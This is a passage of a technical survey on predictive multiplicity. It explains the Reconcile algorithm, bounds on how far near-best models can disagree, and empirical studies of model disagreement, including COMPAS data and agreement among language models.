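The proof applies to any kind of model, however the analyst built it, so a neural network and a one-page flowchart can falsify each other in this way.

### How a patch improves a model

The remedy is a patch, which adds one constant to a model's predictions on one group and leaves the rest unchanged. Let g be the group's share of the population and Δ the average outcome in the group minus the model's average prediction there. A second lemma is that adding Δ to the model's predictions in the group lowers the model's Brier score by exactly gΔ².

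To see why, take one case in the group with prediction f and outcome y. The patch changes the squared error from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², a reduction of

2Δ(y − f) − Δ².

By definition, y − f averages Δ over the group, so the average reduction there is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Cases outside the group do not change, so the reduction over the whole population is gΔ².

In the loan example, lowering the first model's prediction for group 10 from 0.65 to 0.5 improves its Brier score by 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.005625. Together, the lemmas show that if two models differ by more than ε on a share α of the population, the analyst can improve the Brier score of at least one of them by αε²/8 or more. This guaranteed gain is small, only 0.00025 for two models that differ by more than 0.1 on a fifth of the population. The actual gain can be much larger, and in the loan example it is nine times the minimum guaranteed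 there. But the lemmas are more useful for proving that the models will come to agree than for guaranteeing a big improvement in accuracy.

### The Reconcile algorithm

Roth and colleagues turn the two lemmas into an algorithm called Reconcile. The analyst supplies two models and chooses ε and α. Here α now stands for the share of the population on which some disagreement is acceptable. The algorithm then repeats five steps.

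1. Find the disagreement region of the current models. If it contains less than a share α of the population, stop and return both models.
2. Split the region into the part where the first model is higher and the part where the second is higher.
3. For each model on each part, subtract the average prediction from the average outcome. Square the difference and multiply it by the part's share of the population.
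4. Select the model and the part for which this product is largest, breaking ties in any way.
5. Round the difference to the nearest multiple of 1/m, where m is the smallest whole number that is at least 2/(√α × ε). Add the rounded difference to the selected model's predictions on the selected part, and return to step 1.

The lender runs both original models on each new applicant, because their predictions determine which patches apply, and then applies those patches in order.

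Let B₁ and B₂ be the models' original Brier scores. The main theorem gives three guarantees.

- Each patch lowers the Brier score of the model it changes by at least αε²/16.
- The algorithm stops after at most (B₁ + B₂) × 16/(αε²) patches.
- When it stops, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the population.

By the two lemmas, each patch would lower the Brier score by at least αε²/8 without rounding. Rounding moves the correction by at most 1/(2m), which raises the Brier score by at most 1/(4m²). The choice of m keeps this increase below αε²/16, so each patch still lowers the score by at least αε²/16. The limit on the number of patches follows because a Brier score cannot be negative. The last guarantee follows directly from the stopping rule.

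Agreement about most individuals also implies agreement about large groups. After reconciliation, the two models' average predictions for a group with population share g can differ by at most α/g + ε. With α and ε both at 0.05, the limit is 0.15 for a group containing half the population. For a group containing a tenth, the limit rises to 0.55 because the remaining disagreements could all fall within that group, so there is almost no guarantee of agreement.

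### A worked run

In the loan example, let ε and α both be 0.1 and ignore rounding. The disagreement region contains half the applicants, more than the permitted tenth. All four combinations of model and group tie in step 4, so the algorithm may start with any of them. The table shows one possible order, with each model's predictions for groups 00, 01, 10 and 11.

| Patch | First model (split on a) | Brier score | Second model (split on b) | Brier score |
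|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35, 0.35, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.2275 |
| First model, group 10, −0.15 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.221875 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.2275 |
| First model, group 01, +0.15 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.21625 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65 | 0.2275 |
| Second model, group 10, +0.15 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.21625 | 0.35, 0.65, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.221875 |
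| Second model, group 01, −0.15 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.21625 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.21625 |

After one model is corrected on a group, the other still differs from it by 0.15, which is more than ε. The algorithm therefore makes four patches whatever the order, and the result is the same. The theorem allows up to 7,280 patches here, so its limit can be far higher than the number needed.

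The two final models are identical. They predict 0.35 for an applicant who answers no to both questions and add 0.15 for each yes. Neither is a one-split model, because they make three different predictions and a one-split model can make only two. Both are more accurate than any model in the original class, where the best score is 0.2275.

The final score of 0.21625 is still above the minimum of 0.205 because the algorithm never examined groups 00 and 11, where the two original models agreed. Both models predicted 0.35 for group 00 and 0.65 for group 11, but the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

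A lender who refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 0.5 now accepts groups 01 and 10 under either model, but both groups are exactly at the cut-off. If the algorithm had stopped with predictions of 0.48 and 0.52, the models would have agreed to within ε and still led to opposite decisions. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the method so that the models also agree on the best action for nearly everyone.

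### Why leaving the class need not cause overfitting

Analysts restrict the hypothesis class partly to avoid overfitting. Reconcile accepts and returns models of any form but limits the number of corrections, and Roth and colleagues show that this limit is enough to avoid overfitting.

Their proof counts the models that the algorithm could possibly return. Suppose the analyst fixes f₁, f₂, α and ε before looking at the data. Three facts then describe each round completely: which model the algorithm patched, on which part of the region, and by how much. These facts determine the new models, and therefore the next disagreement region. There are two models, two parts and, by the authors' count, m + 1 possible corrections, which makes 4(m + 1) possible rounds. (Counting negative corrections separately would nearly double this figure, with little effect on the result.) Brier scores cannot exceed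 1, so there are at most 32/(αε²) rounds. The number of pairs of models that Reconcile could return is therefore at most

(4(m + 1))^(32/(αε²) + 1).

This number is enormous, but it is finite and does not depend on the complexity of the original models. For any single pair on the list, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the pair performs much better on the sample than in the population. Adding up these limits bounds the chance that this happens for any pair on the list, including the one the algorithm returns. The same reasoning limits overfitting when a learner searches a finite hypothesis class. Reconcile therefore still restricts which models the analyst can end up with, by limiting how many patches separate them from the original ones.

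The data must be fresh, meaning that neither model was trained on them. Otherwise the list of possible outputs would depend on the sample, and the argument would fail. For example, two models that had each memorised the training set would agree perfectly on those cases, so Reconcile would stop immediately, however much the models disagreed about everyone else.

How much fresh data does the method need? To ensure that the final models differ by more than ε on at most a share 2α of the population, the required number of cases is of the order of

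log(1/δ)/(α³ε²),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and the formula omits constants and smaller logarithmic factors. For comparison, estimating the average outcome to within ε in a single group with population share α takes of the order of log(1/δ)/(αε²) cases. Agreement about nearly everyone therefore costs about 1/α² times as much as agreement about one group's average. With α and ε both at 0.1, and leaving log(1/δ) aside, the two figures are 100,000 and 1,000.

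Roth and colleagues call this a remarkably small amount of data, but with all the constants included, their proof requires about nine million cases to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the models disagree about no more than a fifth of the population. The proof allows for 32,000 rounds of minimal progress, while the loan example needed four. An institution might therefore need far fewer cases, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

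Roth and Tolbert give a more favourable calculation. They set α and ε to 0.05, ask for 95 percent confidence and assume that both models start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. The algorithm then needs about 800 rounds and up to 34,000 cases, again ignoring constant factors. That figure relies on statistical techniques for safely reusing data across rounds, and drawing new cases for each round would raise it to about 960,000. The loan models also start with a much worse Brier score, 0.2275, and worse models require more data.

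None of these figures depends on how many facts the lender records about each person. Someone might object that two applicants with the same record can still differ, so the models predict averages for types of people rather than individual probabilities. Roth and colleagues reply that the analyst can add any missing facts to the record. Their guarantees would be the same even if the record listed the position of every molecule in the applicant's body.

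### Earlier ways of testing and combining forecasts

The idea of testing one forecaster against another comes from economics. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 40 percent chance happen 40 percent of the time, and likewise for every other number. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass this test by randomizing their predictions in a suitable way. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, therefore proposed cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster on the occasions when all the forecasters make a particular combination of predictions. Suppose that in many months one expert gives a 40 percent chance of rising unemployment and another gives 30 percent. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40 percent and 30 percent of those months, so at least one expert fails. A forecaster who predicts the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long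 run. The paper's main results concern infinite sequences of forecasts, whereas Reconcile works with a finite sample.

This way of correcting a model comes from research on fairness. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) point out that a lender can be calibrated for a disadvantaged group by giving every member the group's average risk, which harms the members who would repay. They propose multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated on every group in a large collection, such as all sufficiently large groups that a small decision tree can pick out. These groups may overlap. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a group on which the model is miscalibrated and corrects its predictions there. Like Reconcile, it doesn't restrict the form of the final model, but they prove that the model still performs well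 on new cases.

Multicalibration alone does not make models agree, because two models can pass every check in the collection and still differ on groups outside it. For example, if the collection contains only the whole population, both one-split models pass. Reconcile adds checks on the groups where the models disagree, even if the analyst had not thought of those groups in advance.

The closest predecessor is the Merge algorithm from *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019). Merge takes two calibrated models, groups people by the pair of predictions they receive, and replaces both predictions with the group's average outcome. In the loan example, each of the four groups receives a different pair of predictions, so Merge returns the true probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8) and reaches the minimum Brier score of 0.205. It does better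 than Reconcile here because it also corrects groups 00 and 11, where the original models agree.

Merge's disadvantage is that it must measure outcomes for every pair of predictions, and many pairs may contain few people. Roth and colleagues estimate that an adapted version would need on the order of log(1/δ)/(αε⁴) cases, which equals Reconcile's requirement when α and ε are the same. Merge needs less data when α is smaller than ε, and Reconcile needs less when α is larger. For example, to make predictions agree to within 0.01 for 90 percent of people, Reconcile needs about a hundredth as much data as Merge. Either algorithm supports the same general argument.

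The conclusion also resembles a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start with the same beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge, those conclusions must be the same, even if the two have seen different evidence. Roth and colleagues assume that the two parties accept the same data, or the same way of collecting data, and are willing to change a model when the data contradict it. They do not assume that the parties start with the same beliefs.

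### Improving models instead of choosing among them

Many researchers have found pairs of equally accurate models that disagree widely, which may seem puzzling if such a pair can always be used to build a better model. Roth and colleagues answer that predictive multiplicity comes from restricting the class of models, for example to linear classifiers, decision trees of limited depth or neural networks with a fixed architecture. An analyst who searches such a class can find two models that tie for best because the patched model that would beat them both is outside the class, as with the two one-split models.

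*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) likewise contrasts Reconcile with work on Rashomon sets, which stays within a chosen class. This contrast does not show how far the restriction explains the disagreements that researchers have observed. Roth and Tolbert say that standard training methods can produce models that disagree substantially. They claim only that an analyst who finds two such models does not have to accept the disagreement.

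The case against choosing between two equally accurate models is stronger when accuracy is measured by the Brier score. Only the true probabilities achieve the lowest possible expected score, so when two models tie exactly in the population but make different predictions, neither gives the true probabilities. An analyst who picks one of them knows that it is wrong and can use the disagreement to decide where to look for errors.

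Roth and Tolbert apply this reasoning to a hospital that predicts which patients will need readmission within 12 weeks of discharge and sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. If the hospital has two equally accurate models that disagree, its choice between them determines which patients receive visits, and it has no good reason to give to the patients who miss out. Roth and Tolbert advise the hospital to reconcile the models, act on the improved predictions, and repeat the procedure if someone later proposes another model that disagrees with the improved one.

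The same rule can apply to a whole Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that reconciles pairs of models from the set, using cases held back from training to determine which model in a pair is wrong. An analyst who has found many good models can then use them to correct one another instead of choosing one as it is.

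## Whether restricting the class causes the disagreement

Roth and colleagues attribute predictive multiplicity to the restriction of the hypothesis class. A few lines of algebra confirm this for exact ties under the Brier score, because two models that tie for best in a class can disagree only if the class excludes their average. The same algebra does not establish the claim for near-ties, which a Rashomon set also allows when its tolerance is above zero.

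### The midpoint identity

Let f₁ and f₂ be two models, and let f̄ be their average, which predicts the number halfway between their predictions in every case. For a case with outcome y, the two models' errors are r₁ = f₁ − y and r₂ = f₂ − y, and the average's error is (r₁ + r₂)/2. The difference between the two predictions is r₁ − r₂, because y cancels. For any two numbers,

(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)²,

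and the last term is four times the squared error of the average. Taking the mean over the population gives the midpoint identity:

D = 2(L(f₁) + L(f₂)) − 4L(f̄).

Here L is the expected Brier score and D is the mean squared disagreement, the average of (f₁ − f₂)² over all cases. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues, including Roth (2026), use the identity to limit how far two models can disagree. Earlier authors mostly used an equivalent equation to calculate how much averaging models improves accuracy. If two models have the same expected Brier score, the average of their predictions has a score D/4 lower.

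In the loan example, the two best one-split models each score 0.2275. Their average matches the predictions Reconcile reached, so it scores 0.21625. The identity gives D = 2 × 0.455 − 4 × 0.21625 = 0.045. Calculating D directly gives the same value, since the predictions differ by 0.3 for half the applicants and 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045.

The identity holds however the analyst built the models and however noisy the outcomes are, but only for squared error. Eaton and colleagues prove a version with "at most" in place of "equals" for other losses that curve upwards steeply enough. Nothing similar holds for yes/no decisions, because there is no halfway point between yes and no.

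### Classes closed under averaging

Some classes contain the average of any two of their members. All linear functions of the features form such a class, because the average of two linear functions is linear. Suppose f₁ and f₂ belong to a class of this kind and each has a Brier score within θ of the best score in the class, L*. Their average is also in the class, so it cannot score below L*. Putting these facts into the identity gives

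D ≤ 2(L* + θ + L* + θ) − 4L* = 4θ.

At a tolerance of zero, D is zero and all the best models make the same predictions, however narrow the class is and however badly its models predict. A linear function of two features may be a crude model of default, but only one set of linear predictions minimizes squared error. So restricting the class produces ties between models that disagree only if the class also leaves out averages of its members.

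Breiman's example of regressions that use five of thirty variables meets that condition. The average of two such regressions can use as many as ten variables, which is over the limit. Without the limit, the class would be closed under averaging and the best predictions would be unique.

In linear regression with correlated features, by contrast, the Rashomon set is a long ellipsoid of models that weight the features differently but make nearly the same predictions for the applicants in the data. Without a penalty on the coefficients, a linear model's extra loss on the training data exactly equals the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best linear model. Moving weight from one correlated feature to another therefore adds little loss, because it hardly changes the predictions.

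Two models at opposite ends of that ellipsoid reach the limit of 4θ. Each has a loss θ higher than the best model's, and because they differ from the best model by equal amounts in opposite directions, their mean squared disagreement is 4θ.

A limit on the mean squared difference can still allow large differences for individuals. At a tolerance of 0.01, D can be 0.04, the value for two models whose predictions differ by 0.2 for everyone. The share of people whose predictions differ by more than ε is at most 4θ/ε². To ensure that at most 4 percent of people have predictions more than 0.1 apart, the tolerance would have to be 0.0001.

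### Classes that leave out the average

Decision trees of limited depth are not closed under averaging, and neither are neural networks of limited size. But the average of two such models belongs to a class that is not much larger. For two trees of depth d, the analyst can attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first and label each new leaf with the average of the two predictions. The resulting tree has depth at most 2d. For two networks with n internal units each, the analyst can place them side by side and average their outputs, which makes one network with 2n internal units.

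Let H be any class that contains the average, and let L*(F) and L*(H) be the best scores in the original class and in H. The average scores at least L*(H), so for two models within θ of the best in F,

D ≤ 4(L*(F) − L*(H)) + 4θ.

The first term is four times the accuracy gained by moving to the larger class. In the loan example, F contains trees of depth one and H contains trees of depth two. The best tree of depth two predicts the true probability in each group and scores 0.205, so the bound at a tolerance of zero is 4 × (0.2275 − 0.205) = 0.09. This is twice the actual disagreement of 0.045 because the average of the two splits isn't the best tree of depth two.

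So a restriction lets tied models disagree only to the extent that it reduces accuracy. If doubling the permitted depth would barely improve the predictions, near-best trees of the original depth must nearly agree, even if the trees look nothing alike. This holds even when the predictions are poor. The more obvious argument, that two models with almost no error must agree because both match the outcomes, amounts to dropping the last term of the identity. In the loan example it gives a limit of 0.91, which is too high to be useful.

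The converse is false, because a restriction can increase the loss without producing any disagreement. Marx and colleagues' example has four equal groups in which the outcome is positive when exactly one of two features is "yes". If a tree can split only once and is evaluated with the Brier score, its best prediction is 0.5 for everyone, whichever feature it uses. A tree of depth two would predict every outcome correctly, so the bound is 1, even though the tied trees agree completely.

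Eaton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to four common methods of training.

| Method | Class that contains the average | Limit on mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking of k models | Combinations of both teams' models, 2k in all | 4 × the expected gain from stacking 2k models instead of k |
| Gradient boosting with k rounds | Combinations of any number of the same small models | 32τ²/k, plus a term for imperfect rounds |
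| Neural networks with n units | Networks with 2n units | 4 × the gain from 2n units, plus 4θ |
| Regression trees of depth d | Trees of depth 2d | 4 × the gain from depth 2d, plus 4θ |

In stacking, a team trains k models independently and then uses linear regression to find the best weighted combination of them. If two teams do this separately, the best combination of all 2k models is at least as accurate as the average of the two teams' results, and each team's k models are in effect a random half of the pool. The expected disagreement is therefore at most four times the gain from pooling. Eaton and colleagues also construct cases that come arbitrarily close to this limit, so the factor of four cannot be reduced in general.

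One of their examples shows that greater agreement does not always mean greater accuracy. Suppose one model in a thousand predicts perfectly and the rest are useless. If two teams each stack ten models, both will almost certainly miss the perfect one, and they will agree on poor predictions. With about a thousand models each, one team may well find the perfect model while the other misses it, and the two will then disagree widely.

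Gradient boosting adds one small model at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Even if each tree is restricted to depth five, the sums of such trees form a class that is closed under averaging. Disagreement therefore falls towards zero as the number of rounds k grows, at a rate that depends on τ, the total weight needed to write the best possible sum. The guarantee assumes that each round finds nearly the best small model to add. The squared shortfalls add up from round to round, so a poor search can undo the benefit of more rounds. A variant of the algorithm caps the total weight, which lets the analyst trade some accuracy for more agreement.

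For stacking, networks and trees, the limit depends on the slope of the curve of error against size, which the analyst can estimate. Eaton and colleagues suggest doubling the size repeatedly, measuring the error on held-out cases, and stopping when a further doubling would lower it by less than a chosen amount s. Such a size always exists, because errors cannot fall below zero, so if the error starts at 1 or less, at most 1/s doublings can each lower it by s or more. But the guaranteed size can be as large as 2^(1/s), or 2¹⁰⁰ when s is 0.01, so in practice the measured curve matters far more than the guarantee.

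Studies of neural networks have found that error often falls towards some floor as the network grows, with the error above that floor proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the network's size. When it does, the limit on disagreement shrinks at the same rate. Eaton and colleagues report that γ typically ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 in large networks. Halving the limit requires a network four times as large when γ is 0.5, and about a million times as large when γ is 0.05.

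### Near-ties without any restriction

Some disagreement remains even when the class contains every possible function of the features. In the loan example, the best model in this unrestricted class predicts the true probabilities and scores 0.205. The class also contains a model that is 0.1 too high in every group and another that is 0.1 too low.

| Group | True probability | High model | Low model |
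|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each model has a loss of 0.205 + 0.1² = 0.215, so both are in the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.01. Their predictions differ by 0.2 for every applicant, so their mean squared disagreement is 0.04, which equals the limit of 4θ. With the same cut-off of one half, the lender would turn away three of the four groups under the high model and one under the low model. Both models are more accurate than any one-split model. A positive tolerance is therefore enough to produce predictive multiplicity, even without restricting the class.

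Roth and his co-authors could answer that nobody has to accept these two models, because their average is the true model and adding a constant to either one would repair it. That is correct, and it supports their main claim that if two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. But it doesn't support their explanation of the multiplicity other researchers measured, because those researchers generally used tolerances above zero. Some of that disagreement may come from the class and some from the tolerance, and ambiguity and discrepancy don't measure the two separately.

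Sometimes the analyst chooses the tolerance, and sometimes a lack of data forces it. The gap of 0.01 between either model and the true probabilities reaches twice its standard error with about 330 past applicants, and a gap of 0.001 does so with about 3,300. With fewer cases, an analyst cannot reliably distinguish such models from the best one.

### Samples, optimisers and missing variables

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect by whether they would persist with more data or a different procedure. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes, and they fade as data accumulate. Structural causes, such as unrecorded variables and loss functions with many separate low points, persist even if the analyst collects more cases of the same kind. Procedural causes are the analyst's choices, including the restriction of the class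 and the limits of the algorithm that searches it.

In the loan example, lenders can disagree because their samples are small or because the class is restrictive. Suppose two lenders place no restriction on the model, and each estimates every group's default rate from ten applicants in that group. Their estimates vary by chance, and the expected mean squared disagreement between them is 0.041, almost as much as between the two one-split models. With 250 applicants per group, it falls to 0.0016. If each lender must use a one-split model and they choose different splits, their disagreement stays near 0.045 however much data they collect.

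Search algorithms add to the disagreement because they often stop short of the best model. The neural network that training produces depends on the random starting point, the order of the training cases and when training stops. Common tree algorithms choose each split without looking ahead, and Parikh notes that they rarely find a tree in the Rashomon set of the best sparse trees. In the bound of Eaton and colleagues, θ reflects both unlucky samples and failures of the search, since each leaves the model some distance above the best score in its class, while the other term reflects the restriction. An analyst who wants more agreement therefore needs to know which term is large, because enlarging the class doesn't fix a poor search.

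Some of Parikh's causes produce different descriptions of a model but not different predictions. Swapping two units in a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of ten units has more than three million equivalent arrangements. The lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, can also have several solutions when features are correlated. By the midpoint identity, these solutions must make the same predictions on the training data. If they did not, their average would have a lower squared error and no larger a penalty, so they would not be solutions.

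Missing variables have a similarly limited effect on predictions. Parikh compares them to partial identification in econometrics, where even unlimited data can only narrow a quantity to a range. For example, records of who took a drug and who recovered may be compatible with many effect sizes if an unrecorded trait influenced both. But predicting an outcome from recorded facts is easier than estimating an effect. Suppose an unrecorded fact, such as job security, determined which applicants in group 10 would default. The best prediction from a and b alone would still be 0.5. The missing fact makes the predictions less accurate and leaves open why people default, but it does not create a second optimal model.

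A change of population is more serious, because two models that are near-best in one population may be far from it in another. The midpoint identity still holds, but the bound of 4θ no longer applies. Parikh describes experiments in which neural networks with similar accuracy on held-out data behaved very differently on cases from elsewhere. Even within one population, the bound limits only the mean squared disagreement. If that is 0.01, the two models could still predict 0 and 1 for one person in a hundred and agree about everyone else.

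Restricting the class can also reduce disagreement. According to Parikh, a restriction that keeps the true model and removes poor alternatives shrinks the Rashomon set, whereas one that excludes the true model tends to leave many similar approximations. The loan example includes both kinds of restriction. The class of models that start from a base risk and add the same amount for each "yes" contains the true model, which starts at 0.2 and adds 0.3. At a tolerance of 0.01, the good models in this class give an applicant in group 10 a risk between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 when the class is unrestricted. The one-split class excludes the true model, and even at a tolerance of zero, its good models disagree on whether this applicant's risk is 0.35 or 0.65.

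Nobody knows beforehand whether a restriction keeps the true model, so an analyst cannot choose a class on that basis alone. Comparing the best score in the class with the best score in a larger class gives some evidence. If the larger class does no better, the restriction has probably not removed anything that matters for prediction.

### The cost of having to return a member

Learning theory gives a separate reason to think that the average matters. Suppose an institution has several fixed models and some fresh cases, and wants to predict nearly as well as the best model. Under squared error, an improper learner, which may return a weighted average of the models, can do this with much less data than a proper learner, which must pick one.

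Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, prove a lower limit for every rule that picks a single model. They imagine M possible situations. In each, a different model is the best, by a margin of (σ/2)√(log M/n), where σ is the standard deviation of normally distributed noise. Whatever rule the learner uses, in at least one of these situations its expected loss exceeds the best model's by at least

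cσ√(log M/n),

where c is a positive constant. Picking the model with the lowest training loss achieves this rate, so no other way of picking one can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Their improper learner begins by giving every model the same weight. After each case it multiplies each model's weight by exp(−loss/β), where β is a fixed number, and rescales the weights to add up to one. At the end it averages the weights over all the rounds and uses them to combine the models' predictions. In the same situations, the combined model's expected loss exceeds that of the best single model by at most

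C(σ² + 1)(log M)/n,

for some constant C. They prove the same rate for other losses that satisfy a condition on their curvature.

With 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the rate is 0.026 for a proper learner, which picks one model, and 0.0007 for an improper learner, which combines them. To reach a rate of 0.01, the proper learner needs about 69,000 cases and the improper learner about 700.

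The midpoint identity suggests why. If two models disagree, the difference between their training losses varies by chance, on the order of 1/√n. When the true gap is about that size, the learner will often pick the worse model and increase its loss by that amount. Averaging the two avoids the choice and lowers the loss by D/4, which does not shrink as n grows. If the two models nearly agree, the choice hardly matters. The proof uses an extreme version of the first case, in which each single model has a loss of about 1/2 and an equal mixture of all M has a loss of about 1/(2M).

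A combination of models can have a low expected loss and still do badly on an unlucky sample. *Progressive Mixture Rules Are Deviation Suboptimal* (Audibert, 2007) studies this kind of mixture, whose expected excess loss is of order (log M)/n, and shows that for some sets of models its excess loss on an unlucky sample is of order 1/√n. Both results hold because the mixture can also do better than the best single model, and those gains offset the bad samples in the average. Audibert gives another algorithm that avoids this problem. Picking the single model with the lowest penalised training loss does not avoid it, because Audibert finds that this method is suboptimal too.

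For infinite classes, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, compared convex classes, which contain every weighted average of their members, with non-convex classes. Let κ be the acceptable excess loss and δ the acceptable probability of failure. They showed that a convex class of limited complexity needs at most on the order of (1/κ)(ln(1/κ) + ln(1/δ)) cases. For a non-convex class, they stated that a proper learner needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/κ² cases.

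The proof of that second statement had a gap, which *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* pointed out without settling whether the statement was true. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson later published *Correction to “The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss”* (2008). The lower limit for picking from a finite set does not depend on their proof.

*Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* also shows that a proper learner can achieve the fast rate in a non-convex class for most true models. Its speed depends on how far the true model is from those with more than one best approximation in the class. In the loan example, the true model is one of these, because the two splits approximate the true probabilities equally well. Having to return a member of the class therefore slows learning most near the ties that produce predictive multiplicity. Away from these ties, an analyst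 who insists on a single tree may learn just as fast as one who does not.

### Agreement among fifty language models

If restriction were the main cause of disagreement, models from very large and flexible classes should agree more. Large language models, neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, offer some evidence. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 of them on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The open models had between 1 and 141 billion parameters, and the rest were leading commercial systems. According to their code repository, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, they kept the models whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the best, which amounts to a Rashomon set with a tolerance of five percentage points.

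Gorecki and Hardt found real similarity between the models, but they rarely found people whom every model rejected. The results fell between two extremes. In a "monoculture", all the models behave like a single model, so a person rejected by one is rejected by all. At the other extreme, multiplicity is so wide that outcomes depend heavily on the choice of model.

Eaton and colleagues say their theorems may help explain why the models agree more than they would if they made their errors at random. This agreement is consistent with the theorems but is weak evidence for them. The theorems concern models that are close to the best in their class for the task, and nobody has shown this for language models that answer from a prompt without training on the task. The models may also agree because they learned from similar text. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*,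 examined more than 350 language models and found on one leaderboard that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Shared developers and architectures accounted for part of the similarity, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Eaton and colleagues' bound does not require the shared predictions to be right, so it could also apply to these shared errors.

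Whether models agree "more than at random" also depends on how much agreement the analyst expects by chance. Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, are both right or both wrong on 68 percent of questions. If half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60 percent of the others right, their accuracy is still 80 percent, but they agree 76 percent of the time without influencing each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this kind of adjustment in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* for two sets of test results, covering 72 and 451 language models. Allowing for the difficulty of each question removed much of the apparent excess agreement and in some cases reversed it.

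The adjustment can also hide real similarity between models. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When they analysed only the forests, the forests seemed independent, because any case that all of them got wrong counted as difficult. The forests' similarity became visible only after they added other kinds of model to the comparison.

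The mean squared disagreement D avoids this problem, since it measures the distance between two sets of predictions and needs no assumption about chance. A closer test of the theorems would be to train models of increasing size on one task and check whether D falls as the gain from each doubling in size shrinks. Increasing the size would not remove every source of disagreement. Gorecki and Hardt found that rewording the prompt changed some of the predictions of a single language model, whose architecture, training data and weights stayed the same.

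## How much good models disagree in real data, and how far reconciliation removes it

An analyst can calculate limits on how much good models disagree, but must search real data to find the actual disagreement. The search is hard because ambiguity and discrepancy depend on the most unusual members of the Rashomon set, which ordinary training rarely produces. Marx and colleagues proposed these two measures and were the first to measure them, using eight prediction problems from American criminal records, such as whether someone will be arrested again after release and whether someone will fail to appear in court.

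### Searching for the models that disagree most

The hypothesis class was linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict "yes" when the total passes a cut-off. Marx and colleagues searched this class with integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Here those quantities record whether a model is right or wrong about each person. The solver either proves that its answer is the best in the class or reports how far from the best it might be.

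1. Find the linear classifier with the fewest training errors and use it as the baseline.
2. Among all classifiers whose error rate is within the tolerance, find the one that disagrees with the baseline about the most people. This gives the discrepancy.
3. For each person, find the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction. If its error rate is within the tolerance, count the person towards ambiguity.

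The third step needs a separate search for every distinct record. Each search finds how much accuracy must be lost to change one person's prediction, so together the searches give the ambiguity at every tolerance.

One problem was to predict rearrest for 5,380 people in the COMPAS data from 18 features. The best linear classifier misclassified 32.7 percent of them. Among competitors with error rates within one percentage point of that, the one that differed most had an error rate of 33.6 percent and changed the predictions for 17 percent of people. On held-out cases, the same two models disagreed on 15 percent. The choice among good models could change the prediction for 2,355 people, an ambiguity of 44 percent.

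The two models disagreed far less than they could have, since the baseline's error rate alone would allow a discrepancy of up to 66 percent. Where they did disagree, neither did much better than chance. Exactly one of two conflicting yes/no predictions is right, and the two error rates differ by only 0.9 percentage points, so the baseline must be right for about 53 percent of the people they disagreed on and its competitor for about 47 percent.

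Across the eight problems, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4 to 53 percent. The highest figure was for predicting violent crime in the COMPAS data, where the choice of model could change the prediction for 73 percent of African Americans and 37 percent of white people. Adding a second criterion did not always narrow the choice to one model. For rearrest, Marx and colleagues found 102 models that made different predictions but were all within one percentage point of the best model in both training error and the disparity between African Americans and others.

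### How much a sample of models misses

Where no exact search exists, an analyst must rely on a sample of good models, which may miss most of the conflict. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions on the COMPAS rearrest data, each with a different penalty on the coefficients. Ambiguity was 10 percent in this pool, compared with 44 percent in the exact search, and discrepancy was 7 percent, compared with 17 percent. Part of the gap arose because the pool had a less accurate baseline.

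In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues came much closer with a sample of decision trees. They wanted a method that any company could use, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons". They consider a system unreliable for a person if equally good models disagree about that person.

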